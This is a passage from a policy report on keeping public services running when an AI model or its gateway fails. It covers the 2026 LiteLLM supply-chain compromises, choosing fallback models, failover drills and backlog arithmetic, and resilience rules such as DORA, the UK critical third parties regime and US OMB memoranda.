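An office can install a switching layer, often called a gateway, so that it can use a second provider without rewriting its software each time. The office's software sends every request to the gateway in one format. The gateway adds the provider's access key, translates the request into the provider's format and sends it on. If the provider returns an error or takes too long, the gateway tries the next provider on its list, and the office gets the result a few seconds late.

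British departments already run gateways. Equal Experts, a contractor that worked on one for HM Revenue & Customs, reports that the gateway had 16,000 active users in its first week. The Ministry of Justice runs a central gateway on LiteLLM, an open-source package that can call more than 100 models. The software is cheap to run. The ministry's *data-platform-llm-gateway-development* puts the cost of an earlier gateway at about $278 a month in March 2026, although that was a development version and the total does not show model use separately.

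Redbox, the assistant for civil servants, let users choose from a range of models, according to DSIT. Someone who gets an error from one model can pick another. This works well when a person is at the screen, but not for software that sorts letters overnight with nobody there to switch models.

A gateway is also a new component that every request must pass through. The Ministry of Justice's gateway runs on AWS's servers and keeps its data in an AWS database, so an AWS outage could stop it even if the backup model ran on another company's cloud. Because a gateway holds the keys to every provider, it is also an attractive target for thieves.

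### The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the index Python programmers download packages from. The added code searched each computer it ran on for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its releases.

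PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked the altered versions. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the index and has the upload times, so its figure is probably more accurate. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help train AI models, said it was one of thousands of firms affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

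PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. Users who had pinned their software to an older version did not receive the altered code. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, also avoided it because LiteLLM pins the packages inside the image.

In October the container images were compromised too. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file LiteLLM published by mistake in May, which contained the master key to an internal tool. LiteLLM soon removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to obtain a token that gave control of all LiteLLM's code.

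LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office before publishing a release. That week the company had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

The altered version went out at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM froze the package at 13:23 but took until 14:20 to remove the container images, because it had to wake the people with access to them. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the package had about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen AWS credentials could reach. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, and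 no public account connects either compromise with the Ministry of Justice's gateway.

LiteLLM told users to change every password and key accessible from an affected computer. An office that kept the keys for its main and backup models in the same gateway would have had to revoke both. Neither model would have worked until the office installed new keys, so having a second provider would not have prevented an outage.

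Some gateways are easy to break into. For *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned about 3,000 internet-facing LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The US cybersecurity agency has added a LiteLLM flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

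Offices can reduce these risks without giving up gateways. PyPI advises users to pin versions and to wait, for example three days, before installing new releases other than urgent security fixes. An office could also keep a separate key for its backup model outside the gateway and a tested way of calling that model directly. For a single system that sorts letters, a few lines of the office's own code that try one provider and then the other may be safer than a large package that supports a hundred models.

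### Why a backup fails on the day

A gateway delivers the request to another model, but the prompt inside it was written for the first one. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 and then tested them on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually still beat the originals, but by a smaller margin than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse than the originals.

Rewriting prompts for another model takes longer than one might expect. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that moving an application called Tursio to newer models took significant work, even though the team had prepared a set of tests. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) adds that a team should avoid judging a candidate model with a poorly suited prompt, since performance depends on the combination of prompt and model. The benefits office therefore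 needs a separate prompt for its backup model, and somebody has to update both prompts whenever the benefit rules change.

A backup model may also return its answer in a form the office's software can't process. If the software expects "appeal, urgent" and the backup returns "This is an urgent appeal", a clerk would understand it but the software might reject it. A gateway usually won't fix this, because it converts the technical format around an answer and leaves the wording unchanged. Models that use tools can make format errors there too, such as looking up a claimant's record with the day and month of birth reversed.

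A second provider must also pass the same security and data-protection reviews as the first, because it will handle claimants' letters. Under the earlier three-week assumption, an office that starts the reviews during an outage will either finish them long after the outage ends or break its own rules.

The provider of a backup model may also lack the capacity to take new customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, stopped accepting new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. An office that had planned to subscribe only when it needed a backup would have been unable to do so.

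An existing account is better, but providers limit how many requests each customer can send per minute. The benefits office's 4,000 letters come to about eight a minute over a working day, which should fit within almost any limit. A contact centre with 100,000 conversations a day has over 200 starting every minute, and each needs several requests. It should probably reserve capacity with its second provider, which it will pay for whether or not it uses it.

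### Choosing a substitute by measured capability

An office choosing a backup can't test every model on the market. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to draw up a shortlist from public test results. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, combines 452 benchmarks covering 288 models into ratings for kinds of work, such as processing information, and areas of banking, such as customer management.

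The ratings work much as they do in chess. For each benchmark, Hudson compares every pair of models that have taken it, and the one with the higher score wins. Each result then changes both models' ratings:

change in rating = K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus the model's own. K is 32 times the benchmark's weight, which is higher for benchmarks that still separate the best models and that many recent models have taken. If two models have equal ratings and the weight is 0.5, the winner gains 8 points and the loser loses 8. After 20 rounds of comparisons, Hudson rescales the ratings to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

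To find a substitute, an organisation takes the next-highest-rated model from a different provider for the relevant kind of work. The gap between the two ratings shows how much performance it would lose by switching. Hudson contrasts a fallback 2 points below the main model with one 10 points below. If the main model is rated 70, in the top few per cent, the first fallback is nearly as good, while the second is only at the edge of the top sixth.

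The gap in ratings is a rough guide. Ratings for established models typically shift by up to 2 points when new data arrives, so a 2-point difference may mean nothing. A win by 0.1 percentage points counts as much as a win by 20, so a large gap could reflect many tiny differences in accuracy. Some scores come from the companies that made the models. Public benchmarks for compliance work are scarce, and Hudson says any fallback needs its own operational, security, legal and risk review. The ratings also don't show whether two models run on the same cloud or tend to make the same mistakes.

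Still, a shortlist saves a lot of work, because an organisation like a bank has to vet each provider before testing the provider's model on internal data. The benefits office might cut 288 models to three and then run its 200 test letters through each. If one candidate scores 2 points below the main model but puts only 44 of the 50 test appeals in the right queue, and another scores 6 points below but gets 49 right, the office should take the second.

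A service that writes answers for the public needs broader tests than one that sorts letters. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service runs automated tests against known answers, has experts read conversation logs, and works with the AI Security Institute on red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. A substitute for Claude would have to be tested the same way before an emergency, because experts wouldn't have time to read enough conversations during one.

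### How far behind open-weight models are

Once the office has downloaded an open-weight model, no provider can retire that copy or change how it behaves. The main uncertainty is how much capability the office gives up by switching to it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka takes an open model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

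Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can, even by accident, tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private figure may be closer to what an office would find with its own letters.

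Even a ten-month gap between open and closed models matters little for many public services. If the gap is no wider than that, the best open models in December 2026 should be at least as capable overall as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which offices were using until Anthropic retired it on 30 November. That model dates from September 2025, and a ten-month gap reaches back only to February 2026. But a service that needs the newest closed model, such as one that hunts for software vulnerabilities, could have no adequate open fallback.

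A model's country of origin can also rule it out as a fallback. DWP told Parliament that it uses no open-weight models from Chinese developers. A department with the same position could not fall back on Kimi and would have to choose from models like Ergo, which Amazon released only on 1 December.

### Running a model on government computers

The office also needs somewhere to run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). If engineers compress each parameter to half a byte, the weights take up 1,500 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory, so the office would need two. At the same compression, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one chip. It would do worse on most benchmarks but might sort letters well enough, and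 the office can check this with its test set in an afternoon.

Hosted open models, which cloud companies run for a fee, are a middle option. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best one cost 60% as much as the leading closed model. Several companies can host the same open model, so the office could change hosts and keep the model, but it would still depend on someone else's computers.

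The UK's Department for Business and Trade is one of the few public bodies to have described running its own language models. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025), written by a data scientist at the department, explains that staff wanted to analyse trade agreements, consultation responses and parliamentary debates without sending confidential material to outside AI services. Some teams had already tried running open models on ordinary processors, but these were too slow for the more powerful models.

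The department set up open models on SageMaker, AWS's service for running machine-learning models, inside a private network with no connection to the public internet. It also wrote a software package to help staff use them. A trial with 15 users had no critical problems. Cost was one of the biggest difficulties because powerful models need expensive chips, so the department shared the chips between projects and experimented with running larger models on smaller machines.

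The department designed the system for confidentiality, and the design looks sound for that purpose. It is only partly independent as a fallback. The department's own models would keep working if Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew theirs from Britain, but an AWS failure could take them down along with every service that uses Claude through Bedrock. Fifteen users are also too few to show how the system would perform if a whole department switched to it at once.

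A self-hosted fallback that nobody uses is hard to justify, since the chips cost almost as much idle as busy. A department could use the fallback for routine work, such as summarising old consultation responses overnight, and suspend that work in an emergency. With regular use, engineers would notice faults within a day, and the model would already be loaded when an emergency began.

### Simple rules

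Before language models, offices sorted some of their post with rules. A program can look for a form number, a phrase such as "mandatory reconsideration" (the first stage of a British benefits appeal) or the word "eviction", and choose a queue accordingly. It needs no model or special chips, and it sends the same letter to the same queue every time.

Keyword rules will also make mistakes that a clerk would not. A rule that looks for "appeal" will flag "I do not want to appeal" and miss "I think your decision is wrong". The office can allow for this by using rules mainly to find urgent letters and setting them to flag too many letters rather than too few.

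Partial coverage helps more than it might seem. If rules can sort 60% of the 4,000 daily letters, 1,600 are left for people. Two clerks can sort 800 a day, so the backlog grows by 800 letters a day, compared with 3,200 without the rules. Four clerks could keep up.

### Staff, skills and backlogs

Staff can keep a service running when every model has failed, but usually much more slowly. If an office decides 2,000 cases a day with a model's help and 600 without it, each day of an outage adds 1,400 cases to the queue, and a three-day outage adds 4,200.

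When the model returns, the office has to deal with 2,000 new cases a day before it makes any progress on the old ones. The time to clear the backlog depends on its surplus capacity:

days to clear = cases waiting ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

If the office can handle 2,300 cases a day, it has spare capacity for 300 and needs 14 working days to clear the backlog of 4,200. Spare capacity for 600 would halve that time. With room for only 100 extra cases a day, a three-day outage would disrupt the office for more than eight weeks. An office with no spare capacity would never catch up without overtime or extra staff.

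The order of work also affects how long claimants wait. If staff finish each day's new cases first and use their spare capacity for the backlog, the last of the delayed claimants waits almost three weeks. If they always take the oldest case, nobody waits much more than two working days, though new claimants also face a short delay until the backlog is cleared. Either way, urgent cases should go first, which requires a person or system to identify them.

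Longer interruptions soon become unmanageable. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 12 working days in June. An outage of that length would leave this office with a backlog of 16,800 cases, which would take 56 working days to clear with spare capacity for 300 cases a day.

Fully automatic steps recover faster. The letter sorter could get through three days of post in one night, but the appeals team would find three days of appeals in its queue the next morning. The office should work out its surplus for the slowest step that people have to do.

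Clearing 600 cases a day also depends on staff remembering how to do the work by hand, and those who joined after the model was introduced may never have done it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres found precancerous growths fell from 28% before the centres introduced AI to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall, and sorting letters is a different skill. But if the office's staff had slowed from 600 cases a day to 400, the three-day backlog would be 4,800.

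Practising manual sorting takes fairly little staff time. If each of the benefits office's ten clerks sorted post by hand for half a day a month, they would spend five working days in total and sort about 2,000 letters, a little over 2% of the monthly post. The office could compare their labels with the model's to find errors and add new letters to the test set.

Keeping enough staff is the expensive part of a manual fallback, and offices often buy a model to reduce staff. An office could retain skilled clerks by moving them to other jobs and bringing them back in an emergency, as long as those jobs can wait. The clerks may have no logins or phones during a cloud outage, so the office should keep printed instructions and a recent offline list of its most urgent cases.

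### A failover drill

In a drill, the office deliberately breaks something and watches what happens. Engineers call this chaos testing. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers conduct or require it where applicable. The benefits office could run four drills, setting limits that suit its work.

| Switch off | Measure | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| The key for the main model | Minutes until an alarm, minutes until the backup answers, accuracy on the test letters | Alarm within 5 minutes, backup within 15, at least 49 of 50 test appeals in the right queue |
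| The main cloud platform, in a test copy | Which other systems stop, whether staff can log in | Backup answers and clerks can open cases |
| The switching layer | Time to reach the backup without it | Under an hour, with a key kept outside the gateway |
| Every model, for a working day | Letters sorted, urgent letters missed, letters left over | All urgent letters handled that day, backlog gone within two working days of the model's return |

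A backup model must label at least 49 of 50 appeals correctly, because a lower threshold would let poor models pass more often. A model that mislabels one appeal in ten has about a 3% chance of getting at least 49 right, but an 11% chance of getting at least 48.

Engineers should run fallback drills by disabling the API key, because pressing a "use backup" button doesn't show whether the software detects a failure. They should also test with a slow model, since software that handles errors well may still wait two minutes for an answer. The first drill can use a test copy of the system. Live drills should start on a quiet day, with a supervisor who can end the drill if an urgent letter has been waiting for more than an hour.

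After switching back to the main model, the office should also compare the number of letters received with the number that reached a queue, since letters can be lost or processed twice during the switch. The drill has failed if an engineer needed a step that isn't in the written procedure to complete it, because that engineer may be on holiday during a real outage.

One successful drill is weak evidence that a failover works, because a failover that breaks one time in ten will still pass a single drill 90% of the time. The office would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. It can't run 29 full drills, but it can automate the first drill and switch to the backup for ten minutes every week, which would give it 29 tests in just under seven months. The count starts again whenever the office changes the model, the prompt or the gateway.

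## Rules on disclosure, exit plans and tested fallbacks

No law requires the benefits office to run a failover drill, but a bank in Paris that used the same software for an important function would have to test its continuity plans at least once a year. The rules for public bodies are mostly weaker than those for financial firms, whose regulators have spent years on the problem of suppliers that many firms share.

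Six duties would deal with most of the failures described so far. An organisation would keep a register of its suppliers, find out who supplies those suppliers, hold an exit plan (a prepared procedure for leaving a supplier without interrupting the service), test its fallback, and report serious incidents to someone who can see the whole sector. Its suppliers would give notice of changes that could affect the service. All six duties are of limited use if they cover only the software vendor and not the model its product depends on.

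### DORA and the chain behind a bank

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It contains all six duties in some form. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) in general, and Shelby points out that this includes AI systems that support a financial service, just as it includes any other software.

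Each firm keeps a register of its ICT service contracts and submits it to its supervisor. An EU regulation of November 2024 sets standard templates for the register, according to the law firm Elvinger Hoss (2025). When a service supports a "critical or important function", such as making payments, the firm must also list the subcontractors whose failure would disrupt the service and rank each by its place in the supply chain. If a bank's payments software calls Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the software vendor has rank 1, AWS rank 2 and Anthropic rank 3. British officials preparing for the loss of Claude would need much the same entry for every public service.

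However, the bank decides which functions are critical. If it classes letter sorting as routine administration, it can list the vendor and leave out the companies further down the supply chain. It also relies on the vendor to name those companies. In a 2024 trial by EU supervisors, only 6.5% of nearly 1,000 registers passed all 116 data checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. The checks mostly looked for missing or badly formatted entries, so a register could pass with the wrong supplier in it. A government that started a register of models should expect poor entries in the first year.

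Under *Chapter V* of the regulation, firms "shall put in place exit strategies" for critical functions, taking into account a supplier's possible failure or deterioration. They must document and test these plans, and the contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running. A firm must report a major incident to its supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

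DORA places these duties on the bank, and the bank passes them on to its suppliers by contract. Goodwin, a law firm that advises technology suppliers, lists the usual terms in *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026): incident notices, continuity plans, return of data, termination rights, audits and limits on subcontracting. It expects banks to ask model providers increasingly detailed questions about how their models fail and which cloud companies they depend on.

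Contracts can pass a duty down the supply chain only as far as each company agrees to accept it. Suppose the bank makes its vendor promise 90 days' notice of any change of model, but Anthropic promises the vendor only 60. The vendor can negotiate for longer, keep a tested substitute ready, or sign anyway and risk being unable to give the full notice. The bank can't tell from its own contract which of these the vendor has done. A large bank might get better terms from Anthropic directly, but a vendor with 30 employees probably can't.

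An exit plan also does little to protect against losing a model if the second vendor's product runs on the same model. DORA requires firms to consider, before signing a contract, whether it would increase their dependence on the same or closely connected suppliers. To do this for models, a firm has to know which model the second product uses.

In July 2026 the EU's three financial regulators, the European Supervisory Authorities, addressed frontier models directly in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*. Their main worry was attackers who use AI, but several suggestions would also help when a model goes down or is withdrawn. They suggest inventories that include APIs and AI components, continuity plans for several systems failing at once, and data backups that "are not exposed to the same risks as primary systems". A bank that applied the same idea to models would not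 put its main and backup models behind one gateway. The suggestions are examples in an annex that creates no new requirements, so a bank can decline to follow them.

The same annex is relevant to the objection that a register would help attackers. In it, the authorities warn that attackers can use AI to map a firm's dependencies and find its single points of failure. If so, keeping no register protects a firm less than it used to, because an attacker may map the dependencies anyway, while the firm would have no map of its own. DORA's registers are also confidential. Firms give them to supervisors, who publish only the names of the suppliers they judge critical to the whole sector.

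### The designated companies

The EU published its first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that supervisors collected the registers, assessed how many critical functions relied on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it, and let the suppliers respond before deciding. The 19 companies on the list range from cloud and data-centre companies to network operators and financial software firms, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). They include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

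This may partly reflect the data. The supervisors chose from registers that firms compiled when few of them ran critical functions on language models. A model provider that appears at rank 3, or that the vendor forgot to mention, will also look less important than it is.

In Britain, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", generally on the advice of the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators. The first four designations, of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Parliament had passed the law three years earlier. Tech Monitor says the four companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The regulators' rules also require them to map the suppliers behind their critical services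 and to prepare for a service being terminated.

These rules bind the supplier itself, so a bank doesn't have to negotiate each duty. But they cover AI models only indirectly. If the regulators treat Bedrock as one of AWS's critical services to banks, AWS's map of that service should include Anthropic. A bank that calls Claude through Anthropic's own API gets no such protection, because no British financial regulator oversees Anthropic. On 3 September 2026, that API had errors while Bedrock apparently did not.

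Oversight covers the services these companies provide to the financial sector, not their wider operations, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Public bodies therefore benefit only incidentally. A council would gain if AWS fixed a weakness in a system that banks and councils share, but the regime would not give the council a right to be told about the weakness.

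A designation also can't overrule a foreign government. All four companies on the British list are European subsidiaries of American ones, and companies with American headquarters are prominent on the EU's list. When the EU published its list, risk managers at financial firms were unsure how far regulators could control large foreign technology companies, according to WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*. If the export-control directive of June 2026 had covered every Claude model, AWS's Luxembourg subsidiary could have been unable to supply any of them, even with excellent continuity plans.

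Britain may designate more companies, since the law sets no maximum. Shelby, writing in the month of the first designations, expected them to include major AI providers. Designating Anthropic would give regulators a direct view of its outages and capacity, but it would be harder to justify while the Bank of England believes firms have not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that threaten the whole system.

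### Resilience as a separate question from trustworthiness

Most AI rules cover whether a system is accurate, fair, safe and properly documented. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby argues that a system can pass all these tests and still be a serious weakness, because nobody has asked whether the service would survive without it. A model-risk or ethics committee usually approves the AI, while a separate resilience team keeps the list of services that must not stop, and the two seldom share a register.

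Shelby proposes adding AI to the resilience rules that financial firms already follow. In Britain, a firm must identify its important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption it could accept. It must then map the people, systems and suppliers each service needs, and show that it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario. Shelby would add every AI component to that map, including those inside purchased products.

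Shelby would also change what a tolerance measures. Most tolerances are lengths of time, and a model that answers promptly but wrongly never exceeds them. He gives the example of a lender whose model was built for one group of customers and gradually starts scoring another. Every application gets a score on time and the monitors show no fault, but the decisions get worse. He wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat it as having failed.

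The benefits office could adopt both kinds of tolerance as one-sentence rules. No urgent letter may wait more than one working day, and the model must put at least 49 of the 50 test appeals in the right queue. If the model gets more than one wrong, the office switches to its fallback, as it would in an outage.

Shelby says that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Suppose a payments firm replaces its rules engine for spotting suspicious transactions with a machine-learning model and shuts the engine down, but its register still lists the engine as the fallback. Shelby calls such a fallback fictional and would reclassify the model as one the firm cannot do without.

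Shelby's reasoning is convincing, but he offers little evidence of how common the gap is. He infers it from how firms are organised, his examples are invented, and nobody appears to have tried the framework in a real firm. The Bank of England's 2026 survey gives him some support, since only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth. He also concedes that it is hard to monitor a model that is accessed through another company's interface and may change without notice. Fixed test letters partly solve this problem, because the office needs to see only the model's answers.

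Copying these rules into government would not bring over the supervisors who enforce them. If a bank claims a fallback it doesn't have, a supervisor may ask to see the test results, but nobody routinely asks a council for them. A public-sector version would need an auditor or a central team with the power to request the results of the last drill and the expertise to notice if it was too easy.

### Have exit plans worked in finance?

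No financial regulator appears to have published how many firms have used an exit plan or how often those plans succeeded, even though finance should have the best evidence on them. Without those figures, we have to rely on a few well-known episodes.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts from systems it rented from Lloyds, its former owner, to a platform built by its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. TSB had planned the move for years, and Lloyds's systems were still running. After the move, many customers could not use their accounts, some could see other people's, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. The new platform ran in two data centres, and the company that built it had tested only one of them under heavy use.

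The Wirecard case is closer to losing a model overnight. On 26 June 2020, after an accounting scandal at the German payments company, the FCA ordered its British subsidiary to stop its regulated business. Several apps issued their cards through that subsidiary, and their customers could not spend their money. One of the apps, Curve, had its cards working again within days because it had already been building a replacement, which helped its customers more than a finished written plan would have. Others had to wait until the FCA lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

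Moving a whole bank is far harder than changing the model that sorts letters, so TSB is a poor guide to how long a public body would need. Failures also leave more of a record than successes, because nobody holds an inquiry when a bank changes suppliers without trouble. Still, both cases suggest that the work done before the switch mattered more than having a plan, which is a reason to require test results as well as a written plan.

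The AWS outage of October 2025 affected numerous British financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, even though Britain's impact-tolerance rules had been fully in force since the spring. This doesn't prove that the rules failed, because a bank with a 24-hour tolerance for its app could lose the app for most of a day and still comply. Firms don't generally publish their tolerances, so customers can't tell how many were exceeded.

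### American agencies and their contractors

The main American rules for civilian agencies are two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It continues the yearly inventories and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, provide human oversight, and stop using any that don't comply.

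An agency can stop safely only if the service can run without the model, so the duty to switch off implies a duty to have a fallback. But the memorandum's requirement is about safety, so an agency could meet it with a system that shuts down harmlessly, even if 4,000 letters a day then went unopened.

M-25-22 covers AI purchases and applies to new contracts from autumn 2025. It directs agencies to protect themselves against lock-in through terms on data portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing, and to have vendors give notice before adding new AI features. The notice rule is one of the few anywhere aimed at models that arrive in software updates. Such notice would have warned the benefits office about its letter sorter.

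However, the memorandum excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, so agencies don't have to treat every spellchecker as an AI purchase. The exclusion could also cover widely sold case-management software whose main purpose isn't AI, which is where a hidden model is most likely to be. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, so following them would not have given the Pentagon a list of where it used Claude.

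GSA proposed a stronger contract clause in March 2026, a week after the order to remove Claude. The draft would require companies on GSA's schedule of pre-negotiated contracts to disclose the AI systems they use to perform a contract. It would also make them responsible for the suppliers of those systems, even suppliers that have no contract with the government. A contractor that used Claude through a company-wide account would have to disclose that use, which subaward reports would not have shown.

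The draft would also require AI suppliers to allow any lawful government use, the term that Anthropic had refused. Revealing an agency's dependence on a model is useful whichever companies supply it, but excluding suppliers that restrict use would leave the agency with fewer substitutes if that model became unavailable.

Small suppliers have good reason to object to disclosure rules if every customer writes its own. If a vendor sells letter-sorting software to 40 councils, and each council sends a different questionnaire that takes two days to answer, the vendor spends 80 working days a year on them, over a third of one employee's time. A large competitor has a department for this. If all 40 councils accept one standard form, the vendor might spend three days on it, including updates.

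Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a company with five employees could supply the software that ranks emergency calls. Under DORA, a firm's duties depend on its size and on the nature and scale of its services, and the strictest duties apply only to critical functions. A public-sector rule could similarly require disclosure of the model's name and version for every product, but require tested exit plans only for services whose failure would harm people within days.

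### NIS2 and the AI Act

The EU's NIS2 directive sets security duties for essential services, including hospitals, energy companies and central government bodies. Each member state decides whether to include local government. Organisations covered by the directive must have continuity plans and backups, and must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and many were late.

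NIS2's supply-chain rules focus on an organisation's relationship with its direct suppliers. A hospital would check its software vendor's security, and the vendor might be responsible for its own suppliers, but the hospital has no explicit duty to trace the chain to a model. NIS2 also applies directly to cloud companies and data centres, but it has no separate category for model providers.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required model providers to give technical information, including a model's capabilities and limits, to companies that build products on it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties were written mainly with safety and fundamental rights in mind. The Act doesn't require providers to give companies that build on a model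 any minimum notice before retiring it, and an ordinary outage lasting an afternoon would seldom count as a serious incident.

Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who is eligible for public benefits or dispatch emergency services. Public authorities will have to register their use of most of these systems in an EU database. Shelby reports that the main duties for such uses will begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026 under a political agreement of May 2026, and that the resilience rules in finance already apply.

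These duties probably wouldn't apply to a letter sorter. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and its introductory text gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example. The exemption makes sense in terms of fairness, because the sorter decides nothing about anyone's claim. But if the sorter stops working in an office with two clerks, claimants start missing payments within weeks. The example illustrates Shelby's distinction, since the same system is low-risk under one kind of rule and critical under the other.

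### Guidance and a bill in Britain

The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells government teams to understand a system's whole life, including how to update it and "securely close it down at the end of its useful life". It also says contracts can require suppliers to provide the information needed for the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which lets buyers get the model's name into the contract. But this is guidance, with no penalty for buyers who ignore it, and it doesn't change existing contracts that lack such a requirement.

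The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend Britain's existing rules for essential services to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also let regulators designate suppliers that essential services depend on. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and follow up within 72 hours. An integrator that runs a hospital's systems could therefore come under the law, and a model provider might if a regulator designated it.

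Whitehall departments and councils are largely outside the bill, so the benefits office would gain little from it. In June 2026, MPs proposed an amendment that would make the government publish a strategy assessing the risks of overseas technology in critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026). Such a strategy could identify a dependence on American models, but it would not by itself oblige anyone to prepare a substitute.

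The table compares the rules. Its last column shows whether each one would lead someone to the model behind a service.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status | Duties from the list of six | Does it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms | In force since January 2025 | All six, most strictly for critical functions | Yes, through contracts and the register of subcontractors |
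| UK Critical Third Parties regime | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle | In force, first designations July 2026 | Mapping suppliers, resilience tests, termination plans, incident reports | Only as part of a designated company's service to finance |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | US federal agencies, except for national security systems | Issued April 2025 | Inventory of AI uses, notice of new AI features, terms against lock-in | Sometimes, but many products with embedded AI are exempt |
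| GSA draft clause | Companies on GSA's schedule | Proposed March 2026 | Disclosure of AI systems, including other companies' | Yes |
| NIS2 | Essential services and central government bodies in the EU | In force through national laws | Checks on direct suppliers, continuity plans, incident reports | Seldom |
| EU AI Act | Model providers, and those who build or use AI systems | Model duties since August 2025, main high-risk duties due December 2027 | Information for companies building on models, register of high-risk uses, serious incident reports | Yes, but mainly for safety and rights |
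| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | UK essential services, IT managers, data centres | Bill, before Parliament in June 2026 | Supplier security, incident reports | Only if a regulator designates the provider |
| AI Playbook | UK government teams, as guidance | Published February 2025 | Advice on closing systems and on supplier transparency | If the buyer asks |

Only DORA combines a register that can include the model with a duty to test what happens if the model is unavailable, and it applies to banks. A public body could adopt most of DORA's duties without waiting for Parliament. The benefits office could require in its next software contract that the vendor name every model and host, pass on retirement notices within two working days, and take part in one drill a year. The notice requirement would cut the vendor's assumed delay from two weeks to two days, and the office's migration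 from 84 days to 72. The office would still need to run its reviews in parallel to meet a 60-day deadline.

### Lock-in and the government's reply

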